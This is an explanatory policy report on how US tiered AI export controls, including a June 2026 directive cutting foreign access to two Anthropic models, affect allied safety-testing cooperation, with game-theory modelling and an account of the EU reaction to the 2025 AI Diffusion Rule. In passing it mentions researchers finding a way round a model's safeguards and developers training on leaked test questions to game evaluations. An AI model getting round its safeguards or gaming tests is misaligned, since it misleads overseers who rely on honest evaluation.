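# How unequal AI export controls affect safety cooperation between allies

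## What are tiered AI controls, and which safety work needs allied trust?

Tiered AI controls are rules or practices that give different countries different access to the same AI technology. The United States has applied them to the advanced chips that train and run AI models and, for part of June 2026, to two of the models. Many of the affected countries are US allies. Their governments also test American models for dangerous abilities, exchange findings with the US government and help to write common testing methods. It is an open question whether unequal access harms that work.

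On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to bar all foreign nationals from its latest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (the June directive). Anthropic switched both off for everyone. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the London defence think tank RUSI, concluded that allied users can lose a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, overnight if Washington wishes. Yet safety cooperation requires allies to tell Washington what their own tests find and to warn it when something goes wrong. A British official who reports a new finding about a model must now consider that Britain might lose access to that model the following week.

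### How US export controls work

Export controls long predate AI. The relevant ones here cover dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers these controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the regulations cover all items in the United States, all US-origin items wherever they are, and some foreign products that depend on American technology. Exporters of these items need a licence, an official approval for the transaction, only if another provision requires one. Whether it does depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use.

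The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts destinations into country groups. The Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Difference Between the Various Country Lists in the EAR* explains that these groups mainly determine whether a licence exception may apply, which would let an exporter ship without applying for a licence. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* gives Australia, Canada, France, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom five marks each in Group A, the favoured group, while Singapore has one and Kenya none. EU members differ too, with five marks for Germany, four for Croatia, and three each for Cyprus and Malta. The United States was therefore ranking friendly countries well before it ranked them for AI. But most of those marks record membership of older non-proliferation bodies such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so a government could at least see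 the reasons for its ranking.

Exemptions can depend on an export's purpose as well as its destination. The exemption for cybersecurity tools in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* (2024) has separate wording for "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response", presumably so that a control on hacking tools does not also block warnings about flaws.

Most controls are published rules, but BIS can also tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence for particular exports. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, and the June directive was one. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, traces the directive to two powers, one allowing interim controls on "emerging or foundational" technologies and the other concerning diversion to military intelligence users in countries such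 as China and Russia. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported. Allies can read and dispute a published rule, but they may learn of a letter only when the service stops.

Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The regulations call this a "deemed export", and release includes letting the person inspect the material or discussing it with them. Sharing controlled technology with a Canadian engineer at a laboratory in San Francisco can therefore count as an export to Canada. This rule matters for joint safety work, which consists largely of people from several countries examining the same system. Published information and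 the results of fundamental research fall outside the regulations, as does most information that does not meet their definition of "technology". A published test report can therefore be shared freely, but an unpublished account of how a safeguard works and how it fails might need a licence.

### Chips, weights and use over the internet

Chip controls restrict a country's access to hardware, and therefore its capacity to train and run its own models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the bureau considers to present a higher risk of diversion. Buyers with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting conditions. A country that tolerates evasion could lose its tier, since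 the possible penalties include "downgrading the country's status" in the control system.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model and remove its safeguards without the developer's help, and nobody can reliably recall the copy. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, best known for sorting countries into tiers for chips, also controlled the weights of certain advanced closed models. BIS never enforced it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the November 2026 rule deleted the weights category along with most of the rest of the Diffusion Rule.

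When people instead use a model over the internet, they send requests and receive answers while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer can end this access immediately, which makes it safer to grant.

For years BIS did not regard remote use as an export. In an advisory opinion on cloud computing, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) reasoned that a company renting out computing capacity ships nothing to the customer, so it need not ask about the customer's nationality. That opinion concerned computing power, not AI models, but Mayer Brown cites two later opinions that follow the same reasoning and describes the June directive as novel in treating remote access as an export. Congress also seems to have doubted that BIS clearly had authority over remote access, since the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to grant it, according to Latham & Watkins'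 *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*.

This last form of control affects allied testers most. An institute that tests a model through the developer's own service needs neither a large stock of chips nor a copy of the weights. A bar on use can stop its work the same day, while a chip licence requirement would slow it over years, if at all.

### Safety institutes and the Network

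A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, whatever its official name. Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). RUSI reads these name changes as part of a drift from safety towards national security. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's tasks include research, joint testing with foreign counterparts, and guidance for developers, users and the public, according to its *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*.

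Much of the interest in these bodies comes from pre-release testing, in which an outside body tests a model before its developer releases it. This testing has depended mainly on developers' consent. The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, reported that eight developers agreed at the 2023 Bletchley summit to let the British institute check their products before launch, but that the institute then had trouble getting access to the systems. The EU's AI Office is an exception because EU law lets it demand access to general-purpose models, though RUSI observes that developers are reluctant to open up to it precisely because it is a regulator. An institute outside the United States that wants to test an American model therefore needs the company's goodwill and, as the events of June 2026 showed, also needs Washington not to block access.

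The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) has ten members. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists them as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They set it up in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They renamed it at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when the UK also became its coordinator.

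Membership of the Network does not follow export-control tiers. Kenya and Japan are both members, and France is represented both on its own and through the EU. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) records that in July 2026 the Network publicised a paper by Singapore's institute on how to test whole AI systems. Four months later Singapore was on the American list of chip-diversion risks. The testing work and the chip rule involve different parts of the American and Singaporean governments, and nothing in the rule is aimed at the institute, but Singapore's government has to deal with both.

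### What partners hand over

Testing requires the most from the developer. In the shallowest tests, the tester sends the model questions and reads the answers. Deeper access lets the tester watch the model's internal activity or retrain it. This shows more accurately what the model can do, but it also creates more opportunities to tamper with the model or steal its weights. The tester needs to keep its questions secret too, because a developer can train on leaked questions, which makes the test invalid. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements protect both sides' privacy poorly, especially the tester's. When the tester is a government, its questions about weapons or hacking may also reveal what that government knows.

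The institutes also exchange results with each other, and sometimes staff and computing resources. In the *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*, published by Canada's innovation department (ISED), the two countries promised to arrange secondments and share computing resources. A similar secondment to an American body would involve a foreign national, which would bring in the deemed-export rule. The British and American institutes have the most to share, because the frontier companies are in their jurisdictions. Some withholding is normal even among friendly partners, and *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) argues that it is in the two institutes' own interest to share certain categories of information with the Network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case.

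Incident reporting means telling an authority or another government about harm, near-harm or a serious flaw found in an AI system. The sender discloses details of the flaw and often of its own exposure, such as which ministry used the system and what the attacker reached. If the report leaks before the flaw is fixed, attackers can use it to exploit the system. The recipient may also act on the report in ways the sender did not want. According to press accounts that Mayer Brown cites, the June directive followed a US company's warning that researchers had found a way round a model's safeguards. An allied institute that makes a similar discovery has reason to wonder whether reporting it will lead to every user abroad, including the institute, losing access to the model.

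Agreeing on methods is the least demanding form of cooperation. Members contribute expertise, draft guidance and their reasons for choosing particular test methods. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists what members had agreed by the San Diego meeting: evaluators should fix the purpose of a test in advance, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, report uncertainty, and consider performance in different languages and cultures. How much to disclose remained open. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends "selective disclosure", which means publishing the method but withholding details that would enable misuse or spoil the test. Export law restricts this work less, since the regulations exclude published information and make some allowance for work on published standards. The main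 risk for a government is that its own companies will score poorly under the methods it helped develop.

### Trust, and what would count as damage

Trust between governments has two parts, a belief that the partner means well and a belief that it will do what it has led others to expect. A government can hold one belief without the other. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified the June directive by citing the danger that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models, as Reuters (2026) reported from a copy of the letter. Allies such as Britain and Japan could accept this reason without concluding that the United States wished them harm. They had better grounds to doubt its reliability, because access ended without notice and, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the department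 dropped the licence requirement 18 days later. Still, the order covered allied nationals along with everyone else, and an ally could take that as a sign that its interests had counted for little.

Neither belief is directly visible. What outsiders can observe is behaviour, and each kind of behaviour has other possible causes.

| Sign of damage | What it would look like | What else could produce it |
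|---|---|---|
| Statements | Ministers or institute heads call a partner unreliable, or tie the controls to joint work | A trade or defence quarrel; domestic politics |
| Lost access | An institute can no longer test a developer's models, or tests them later or less deeply | The company's own decision; too few staff |
| Withheld information | Results or warnings stop coming, or come late and thin | Ordinary secrecy about dangerous findings |
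| Withdrawal from joint work | A member drops out of shared tests, meetings or publications | Budget cuts; a change of government |
| Spending on alternatives (hedging) | A government builds or buys other models in case a partner cuts off access | Industrial policy that predates the controls |

Statements and hedging mostly reflect political trust, while withheld information and withdrawal reflect working cooperation. A minister can denounce American unreliability in the same week that technical staff exchange test results as usual. Lost access should be considered separately because it is a direct effect of the controls. A directive that bars foreign testers harms cooperation regardless of what the partners believe about each other's intentions. The lost access becomes evidence about trust only if the partners behave differently once access returns.

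Withheld information is the hardest to detect, because a warning that nobody sent leaves no trace. Dates can rule out the June directive as a cause of some other changes. The Network, for example, took "safety" out of its name six months before the directive.

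## Why might unequal access weaken safety cooperation, and why might it not?

Unequal access could weaken safety cooperation by taking models away from allied testers and giving allies reasons to share less. It could also leave cooperation intact, because allies still need American models and may hope to earn better access. Political scientists developed most of these arguments to explain trade, finance and Western controls on exports to communist states. None of the works discussed here is about testing AI models, so applying the arguments to safety institutes takes some judgement.

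### How unequal access could do harm

Unequal access most directly harms safety testing. An allied institute that loses access to a model can no longer repeat earlier tests, check whether the developer has fixed a fault, or compare results with an American institute that still has the model. Delayed access also does harm, because an institute that gets the model only after release cannot influence whether the developer releases it or with what safeguards.

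Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponised interdependence* that governments get this power from global networks of money and information. These networks concentrate around a few hubs, partly because each new user gains most by joining the hub that others already use. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect") or watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect"), if its own laws and agencies allow this. Their evidence is two histories, one of the internet and one of SWIFT, the service banks use to send each other payment instructions. SWIFT grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. Farrell and Newman conclude that the United States could both watch and cut off SWIFT users if its allies agreed, and that on the internet it could watch without their consent but lacked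 the domestic institutions to cut others off. They call the study a "plausibility probe", which checks that a theory fits some cases but does not fully test it.

Frontier models resemble a hub because a few American companies run them on their own servers, and the June directive used that position as a chokepoint. The panopticon effect also matters to testers. Farrell and Newman describe how US law let the government compel technology companies to produce records about foreigners, so an allied institute that needs to keep its test questions secret may wonder who else could read them once they reach an American company's servers. The comparison with SWIFT is limited because a bank needs the messaging service that other banks use, while a tester or a ministry can switch to another model if a good enough one exists. Farrell and Newman make a similar point about oil, which has too many suppliers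 for any state to control the market from a single point.

Even after a ban that lasts only 18 days, allies have to estimate the chance of another. Keohane (1984) argues in *After Hegemony* that because no authority enforces bargains between governments, each government judges a proposed bargain largely by the other's record. He borrows an example from the economist George Akerlof, in which buyers who cannot tell sound used cars from faulty ones offer less for both, so the owners of sound cars keep them and some good trades never happen. Similarly, a government that cannot judge how firmly its partner is committed will discount the partner's offers. Keohane adds that open decision-making helps because foreign officials can see how much support a promise has. By this reasoning, Washington could have lost credibility even with allies who accepted the June directive's purpose, because it issued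 the directive in a letter to one company without interagency review. Keohane reached his conclusions mainly by deduction and then compared them with the history of post-war trade, money and oil. His work gives good reason to think that reputation matters, but it does not show how much an 18-day ban would damage it.

Doubts about future access could also change what allies tell Washington. An institute that finds a way around a model's safeguards, and fears it will lose access if it reports everything, could tell only the developer, send a summary without the working details, or wait. This could happen without bad faith, since a worried official can find reasons to spend another month checking a result. The institutes with the least secure access have the most reason to withhold findings, and they may know things no one else does, such as how a model behaves in a language only they test.

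Allies may also spend money on substitutes. Farrell and Newman expect states that fear being cut off from a network to insulate themselves from it or build alternatives. Following the political scientist Daniel Drezner, they think the most likely route to a serious loss of American power is for US allies to defect, since West European countries either control important hubs or could plausibly create their own. Mastanduno (1991), in *The United States Defiant*, an essay on US export controls since 1945, reports that by the mid-1980s foreign firms were moving away from American suppliers in the sectors with the tightest controls. An ally that builds its own model needs engineers and computing power that could otherwise go into joint testing, and its institute may end up knowing less about American models. But a substitute can make an ally more candid, because a government that can manage without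 an American model risks less by reporting that model's flaws.

Countries in a lower tier may resent the countries above them and the country that drew up the tiers. Keohane notes that governments sometimes want status for its own sake, and may refuse a deal that benefits them if it benefits others more. So a government might stay out of a useful joint test because taking part would look like accepting its rank.

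Resentment could also change the terms on which countries share. *Reciprocity in international relations* (Keohane, 1986) distinguishes specific reciprocity, in which named partners exchange things of equal value, from diffuse reciprocity, in which members of a group contribute without keeping exact accounts and expect the benefits to even out. The Network's work on common methods depends mostly on diffuse reciprocity. Kenya, for example, gets no particular favour from Canada in return for contributing to a testing guide. If tiers led governments to demand a return for each contribution, sharing would become slower, and institutes with little to offer in return might drop out.

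### Why cooperation might survive

Allies can disagree about access and still cooperate closely. Keohane defines cooperation as governments adjusting their policies to one another when their interests conflict. When each government already helps the others by pursuing its own interests, he calls this harmony, which requires no adjustment and therefore little trust. Some safety reporting comes close to harmony. A British institute that tells a developer about a dangerous flaw in a model protects the model's British users, so it would have reason to report the flaw even if it thought Washington unreliable.

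Dependence gives allies another reason to keep cooperating. Farrell and Newman report that European governments relied heavily on the United States to share surveillance data, and that the United States kept spying on a vast scale even when allies formally objected. More generally, they judged in 2019 that European states put up with American control of global networks because they gained more from it than they lost. An ally with no adequate substitute for American models may, for the same reason, complain in public but keep sharing information.

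In *Coercive Cooperation*, Martin (1992) used game theory, case studies and a statistical analysis of 99 sanctions cases to study how a leading state gets others to join economic sanctions. She found that it often uses threats and promises as well as argument. It wins support by making its commitment credible, which depends above all on whether international institutions are involved and whether it is willing to accept heavy losses itself. Allies would therefore be more willing to accept an American restriction on AI if the United States worked through a shared body and accepted losses at home. The June directive did cause losses at home, since Anthropic's American customers also lost access to the models, but the United States issued it alone.

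Martin's findings apply only partly to tiered controls. She studied countries joining together to put pressure on an outsider, whereas tiered controls restrict some of the countries whose help Washington wants. Pressure also works better when Washington can check whether an ally has helped. It can punish an ally that has not tightened its inspections of chip shipments, but not one that hides a test result Washington does not know exists. Even if allies agree to a restriction, it may not achieve its aim. Drezner (2000) noted that repeated statistical tests had found either no link or a negative one between cooperation among sanctioning states and the success of their sanctions.

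The prospect of moving to a higher tier can encourage good conduct. Mastanduno's essay describes how this worked with countries outside CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on exports to communist countries from 1949. Governments could see what they had to do and what they would get in return. In the 1980s, American officials used access to US technology as leverage over countries outside the committee. Sweden, Austria, South Korea, Spain and Australia tightened their own controls, and Spain and Australia eventually joined. In June 1990, US negotiators endorsed a plan to take East European countries off the list of targets if they could stop controlled technology from reaching the Soviet Union.

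The United States did not always need threats to get allies to cooperate on export controls. *Trade as a strategic weapon* (Mastanduno, 1988) uses government records from the early Cold War to show that the State Department opposed coercing allies into stricter controls and prevailed over officials who favoured pressure. When CoCom cut its main embargo list from 270 items to 167 in 1954, its members improved their enforcement in what Mastanduno calls a tacit exchange for shorter lists. In these cases, though, allies gave better enforcement in return for access or shorter lists. A government today could likewise earn a higher tier by policing chip exports while its safety institute shared no more than before. Offering a higher tier would help safety work only if the conditions included something an institute does, such as protecting test data or reporting flaws promptly.

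Controls may also prevent a leak that would end sharing altogether. During the Cold War, sensitive technology reached the Soviet Union through allied companies, most notoriously in the Toshiba and Kongsberg affair, which Bown (2023) traces to a Soviet importer working with KGB agents and trading companies. Such leaks can also hurt innocent buyers. According to Mastanduno, when equipment from several US firms turned up in the Soviet Union, the US government restricted the licences that let those firms make repeated shipments to approved customers in non-communist countries. If a stolen model or a leaked account of a safeguard would bring a similar reaction, a narrow control now could preserve more cooperation than it prevents. This argument is strong for model weights, which nobody can recall once they leak, and for unpublished details of how to defeat a safeguard. It is much weaker for a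 ban on querying a model that stays on the developer's servers, especially when the user works for an allied government.

Technical staff may keep cooperating while their ministers argue. Keohane maintains that international arrangements are easier to keep than to create. Officials who meet regularly learn whom to ask and whom to believe, and some show each other documents that their governments regard as confidential. Once they have put effort into common methods, continuing to use them takes less effort than starting again elsewhere. Keohane used this argument to explain why the institutions for trade and money outlasted the American dominance under which they began. The Network is only two years old and has had less time to build such habits. Keohane also observes that these contacts are often quite limited at the highest levels of government, where officials decide on bans.

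Personal ties help only as long as staff can legally talk to each other. Mastanduno recounts that in the early 1980s US officials barred some invited foreigners from attending meetings in the United States or from seeing scientific papers and computer programs. A British company, International Computers Ltd., said that Washington had demanded export licences for the knowledge of American engineers the company had hired. Controls like these restrict technical exchange even between staff who want to cooperate.

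### A worked example

In a simple game, the same two institutes might share findings under one set of expectations and stop under another. Suppose they exchange findings at every major model release. Each time an institute shares, it loses c, mostly in staff time and the risk of a leak, and its partner gains b, which is larger than c. If both share, each gains b − c. In a single exchange, each does better by withholding, whatever the other does, although both would gain if both shared. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

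Keohane stresses that the result can change when the same players expect to meet again. Assume that each institute shares until the other withholds, and then stops for good. Let w be the discount factor (how much a benefit at the next release counts compared with one now) multiplied by the chance that access continues until then. Sharing for as long as access lasts is worth (b − c)/(1 − w). Withholding now is worth b once and nothing afterwards. Sharing is at least as good if

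(b − c)/(1 − w) ≥ b, which simplifies to w ≥ c/b.

In other words, an institute will give up c today if doing so brings a benefit tomorrow that is worth at least c after discounting for delay and the risk of lost access. The threshold is the same if each institute plays tit for tat, copying its partner's last move, a strategy that the political scientist Robert Axelrod found does well in many situations. The table uses invented numbers and a discount factor of 0.9 throughout.

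| Situation | b | c | Chance that access continues | w | Threshold c/b | Does sharing last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure access | 3 | 2 | 95% | 0.855 | 0.667 | Yes |
| Insecure access | 3 | 2 | 70% | 0.63 | 0.667 | No |
| Insecure access, with hope of a higher tier | 4 | 2 | 70% | 0.63 | 0.5 | Yes |

With secure access, continued sharing is worth about 6.9, against 3 for withholding once. When the chance of continued access falls to 70%, sharing is worth only about 2.7, so the institute does better by withholding. It withholds because it expects fewer exchanges, even though it likes its partner no less and gains no less from each exchange. The tipping point is a chance of about 74%. If the hope of a higher tier raises the value of each exchange, b, to 4, the tipping point falls to about 56%, and the institute keeps sharing even at 70%. But if it stops believing in the promotion,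 or the promised tier never comes, b falls back to 3 and sharing stops.

The model assumes that both institutes stand to gain and lose the same amounts, although one side's government controls the access and the other's does not. Keohane himself warns that treating such choices as voluntary can hide unequal power. The model also assumes that each institute knows when the other has withheld something, but silence may mean that there was nothing to report. It has only two players, so it cannot show a lower-tier country resenting a higher-tier one. It also leaves out officials who share a warning because they think it would be wrong to withhold it.

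Most importantly, it leaves out any effect that the institute's reports might have on the chance of losing access. If a candid report could trigger a ban, an institute might continue to share routine findings but withhold the most serious ones, which an ally would most need.

### What each account predicts

The arguments for harm and for survival lead to different expectations about what allies will do.

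| What to observe | If unequal access is doing harm | If cooperation is surviving |
|---|---|---|
| Testing after access returns | Institutes test American models less than before | They return to the same depth and pace |
| Serious findings | Reports to Washington become later or vaguer, above all from countries with insecure access | Reports stay as prompt and detailed as before in every tier |
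| Lower-tier countries | They leave joint tests or demand something in return for each result | They improve security, ask for promotion and keep taking part |
| Budgets | Money and staff move from joint testing to domestic models | Spending on domestic models grows without cuts to joint testing |
| Technical staff during a political quarrel | Visits, secondments and joint papers stop | They continue while ministers argue |

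Public compliance does not help to show whether unequal access weakens safety cooperation, because an ally that fears losing access has a strong incentive to follow the rules and praise the partnership even if it is withholding findings. Joint papers are also weak evidence, because an institute can publish harmless work on methods while keeping a dangerous discovery to itself.

Comparing countries in different tiers would be more informative. If tiered controls cause the harm, cooperation should decline after the controls begin, and most in the lower tiers. A general quarrel over tariffs or defence would be more likely to affect countries regardless of their tier. The June directive barred all foreign nationals alike, so it allows only a comparison of allies' behaviour before and after it. The chip rule of January 2025 did put allies in different tiers, even within the EU's single market.

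## What happened when a US chip rule put EU countries in different tiers?

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US government announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which would let ten EU countries keep buying advanced AI chips freely but limit purchases by the other seventeen. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, two days before companies had to comply, so the limits never applied. We can therefore learn a good deal about political trust from the EU's reaction during those four months, but very little about working cooperation.

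### Three tiers and a cap on computing power

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced a worldwide licence requirement for advanced AI chips but eased it for some countries more than others. Commentators called the resulting groups tiers.

The top tier had 18 members besides the United States. Ten were EU countries: France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Ireland, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and Finland. The other eight were the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. A company with both its site and its headquarters in these places only had to sign a one-time certificate. The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran, and the existing strict controls on them stayed in place. Every other country, from Switzerland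 to Saudi Arabia, was in the middle tier and faced a cap, as the research firm Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) noted.

BIS capped each second-tier country at 790,000,000 units of total processing performance in total from 2025 through 2027. The cap didn't depend on population, so India had the same one as Malta. A chip's score is the number of trillions of operations it performs per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip at the time, performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The cap therefore equals 790,000,000 ÷ 15,832, or about 49,900 H100s. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by a Washington think tank, gives almost the same number and estimates that the chips would cost roughly $1.25 billion.

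CSIS also converts the cap into newer chips, about 22,000 B200s or 13,200 GB300s, and describes it as shrinking. The total computing power is the same whichever chip is used, but it would have become smaller each year relative to the leading developers' growing clusters.

A government could double its country's cap by giving Washington assurances about protecting the chips. Companies also had other routes.

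| Route | Who could use it | Limit, in H100s or their equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licence | Buyers in a middle-tier country | About 49,900 per country for 2025–27 |
| Small order | Buyers anywhere outside the bottom tier | About 1,700 per buyer per year, outside the cap |
| National approval | Data-centre operators from outside the bottom tier | About 100,000 per company per country by the end of 2025 and 320,000 by 2027, outside the cap |
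| Universal approval | Data-centre operators headquartered in the top tier | At most 7% of the company's computing power in any one country outside the top tier, and 25% in all such countries together |

These routes made the cap much looser than it looked. If thirty Polish universities had each placed the largest permitted small order in the same year, they could have received about 51,000 H100s without counting toward Poland's cap. PISM's *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025), a note from a Polish foreign-policy institute, questioned whether Washington could stop fictitious companies from doing the same. A single operator with national approval could have installed more than six times the country's cap. But BIS set even that operator's allowance about 12 months behind the computing power it expected the most advanced models to need. A middle-tier country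 could have used American chips in its hospitals, ministries and businesses, but BIS meant to keep it from training a frontier model.

BIS also controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Companies headquartered in the top tier could hold such weights under security conditions, while BIS would normally refuse applications from companies headquartered elsewhere. BIS exempted published weights and the weights of closed models less capable than the best published model. The US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, would have made that comparison with the Department of Energy. Foreign partners might have been more careful about what they told a US testing body that helped decide which models fell under export control.

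More important for testers, BIS placed no new restriction on using models through apps or programming interfaces. An official in Warsaw could have kept testing an American model as before, which the June 2026 directive would not have allowed.

### The countries outside the top tier

The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) lists the 17 EU members that were not in the top tier: Poland, Czechia, Slovakia, Hungary, Slovenia, Croatia, Romania, Bulgaria, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Austria, Luxembourg, Portugal, Greece, Cyprus and Malta. All but Austria, Cyprus and Malta belong to NATO. Albania, Iceland, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Türkiye were also excluded, so the top tier left out 19 of NATO's 32 members. It included Ireland, which is neutral.

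BIS gave two criteria for the top tier. A country's government had to have measures against the diversion of advanced technology, and its economy had to encourage firms to use AI in ways that served the security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its partners. BIS did not explain how any particular country had failed to meet them.

Analysts had to guess why some countries were left out of the top tier. CSIS thought that Washington wanted partners whose re-export controls and enforcement matched its own, and that it saw some East European countries as diversion risks. It pointed to neutrality in Switzerland's case. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) described the top tier as allies that had explicitly sided with Washington on China. Neither account explains every case. The Baltic states were left out even though they had strongly supported US security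 initiatives, and PISM found the omission of Israel and Switzerland as questionable as that of so many EU members.

Poland asked for the reason for its tier and did not get a specific one, according to an interview with its deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, in GrayCyan's *Poland hopes Trump will reverse Biden-era AI chip restrictions*. This weakened the best argument for tiers, that countries will improve their conduct to move up a tier. Unlike Spain and Australia in the 1980s, which knew what Washington wanted from them, a Polish official in 2025 could not tell whether the country needed better customs checks, a different policy on China or something else.

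### National limits in a single market

Goods move between EU countries without customs checks, and the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation (Regulation 2021/821) largely preserves this freedom for sensitive technology. Companies need a licence from a national authority to export listed items from the EU, but they can move all except a short list of especially sensitive items between EU countries without one. Under EU law, a German company could send AI chips from Hamburg to Warsaw as easily as to Munich.

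BIS based its limits on where a company installed its chips and where it had its headquarters, and the single market exists largely to stop such differences from mattering. Suppose a German cloud company in 2025 was choosing between Frankfurt and Warsaw for a data centre with 20,000 H100s. In Frankfurt, it would have signed the certificate, which its supplier would have sent to BIS because the order was large. In Warsaw, it would have needed a licence or universal approval. Universal approval would have let it put at most 7% of its computing power in Poland, so it could have filled the Warsaw site only if it owned about 286,000 H100s worldwide, which few companies did.

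An ordinary licence might have been easier to get, but the rule is unclear about whether the national cap would have applied. One clause presumes approval for any company headquartered in the top tier, while another applies the cap to chips going to any middle-tier country, so a careful lawyer would probably have advised building in Frankfurt. The same is true for Portugal and the other 15 middle-tier EU countries.

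A Polish company could not have avoided the restrictions by moving its project to Germany. Because its headquarters were in Poland, it would still have needed a licence or national approval for a large order, while a German competitor would have needed neither.

The certificate also restricted dealings between European companies. The German buyer had to promise not to pass its chips to any company located or headquartered outside the top tier without American permission. It also had to promise not to rent such a company enough computing power to train a model above the 10²⁶ threshold. EU dual-use law required no licence to send the same chips to Poland. Ordinary cloud services could have continued, since few European customers were training anything that large. However, Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) reported concern that the controls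 would derail plans to train models on European supercomputers.

EU law offered no obvious remedy. The treaty rules on free movement mainly bind the member states, not the United States. The EU's blocking statute forbids European companies to comply with some foreign laws, but only those it lists, which are chiefly American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. The EU therefore had to persuade the United States to change the rule.

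### Did the EU stay united?

The European Commission objected on the day the US announced the rule. In their *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, the commissioners for technology and trade called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". Virkkunen comes from Finland, a top-tier country, and Šefčovič from Slovakia, which was in a lower tier. On 14 January the industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) complained that Washington was treating both EU members and NATO allies unequally. Members of the European Parliament submitted a question to the Commission about the division of the single market, to be debated on 11 February.

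Poland protested most loudly. On 15 January its digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, called the decision incomprehensible and said that Washington did not understand that it had a loyal ally, according to the Polish Press Agency's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025). A deputy foreign minister raised the matter with the US ambassador the same day, and the Americans promised political and technical consultations.

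Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries* (2025) reported that PISM had counted about 5,000 advanced chips in Poland, a tenth of the cap, and that Standerski said the limit would not hold back Polish AI that year or the next, though he worried about the longer term. The ranking itself offended other Poles, and Small Wars Journal's *Chipping Away a Long-Standing Alliance* (2025) collected and translated their reactions. President Andrzej Duda regretted that Poland was not among the countries Washington trusted most. Jarosław Królewski, founder of the AI company Synerise, suggested that the decision might be "the greatest allied betrayal since World War II".

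Besides these complaints about American goodwill, Standerski doubted that US policy was reliable. He told an interviewer that the map was supposed to last until 2027 but that a new administration might redraw it completely, which made it hard to plan public purchases. The policy did change within four months, though in Poland's favour.

The US and Polish governments also disagreed about whether Washington had consulted its allies. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentioned ten months of engagement that included foreign allies and partners. Gawkowski's ministry said nobody had ever consulted it. Export Compliance Daily reported that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, defending the process to reporters, spoke of consulting American industry and lawmakers. The two governments' accounts could both be true if Washington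 had talked mainly to allies it meant to put in the top tier. *Small Wars Journal* blamed this poor communication more than the restrictions for the damage in Poland, but expected defence cooperation to continue. That is plausible, although better communication would not have changed Poland's tier.

The EU stayed united in public. The Commission spoke for all 27 members, and Gawkowski demanded equal treatment for every EU country, not just Poland. Governments in the top tier seem to have left most of the protesting to the Commission and the affected countries, but none appears to have defended the division.

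Poland was also negotiating for itself. Gawkowski raised the country's position with Vice President JD Vance around the time of the Paris AI summit in February. Asked about a move to the top tier, Standerski said there was "a big chance". In its *Letter to the United States Embassy* (2025), dated 27 January, the Polish Information Processing Society (PTI) asked Washington to move Poland to a higher tier and mentioned no other EU country. The letter cited Polish purchases of American weapons and Poland's part in the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq.

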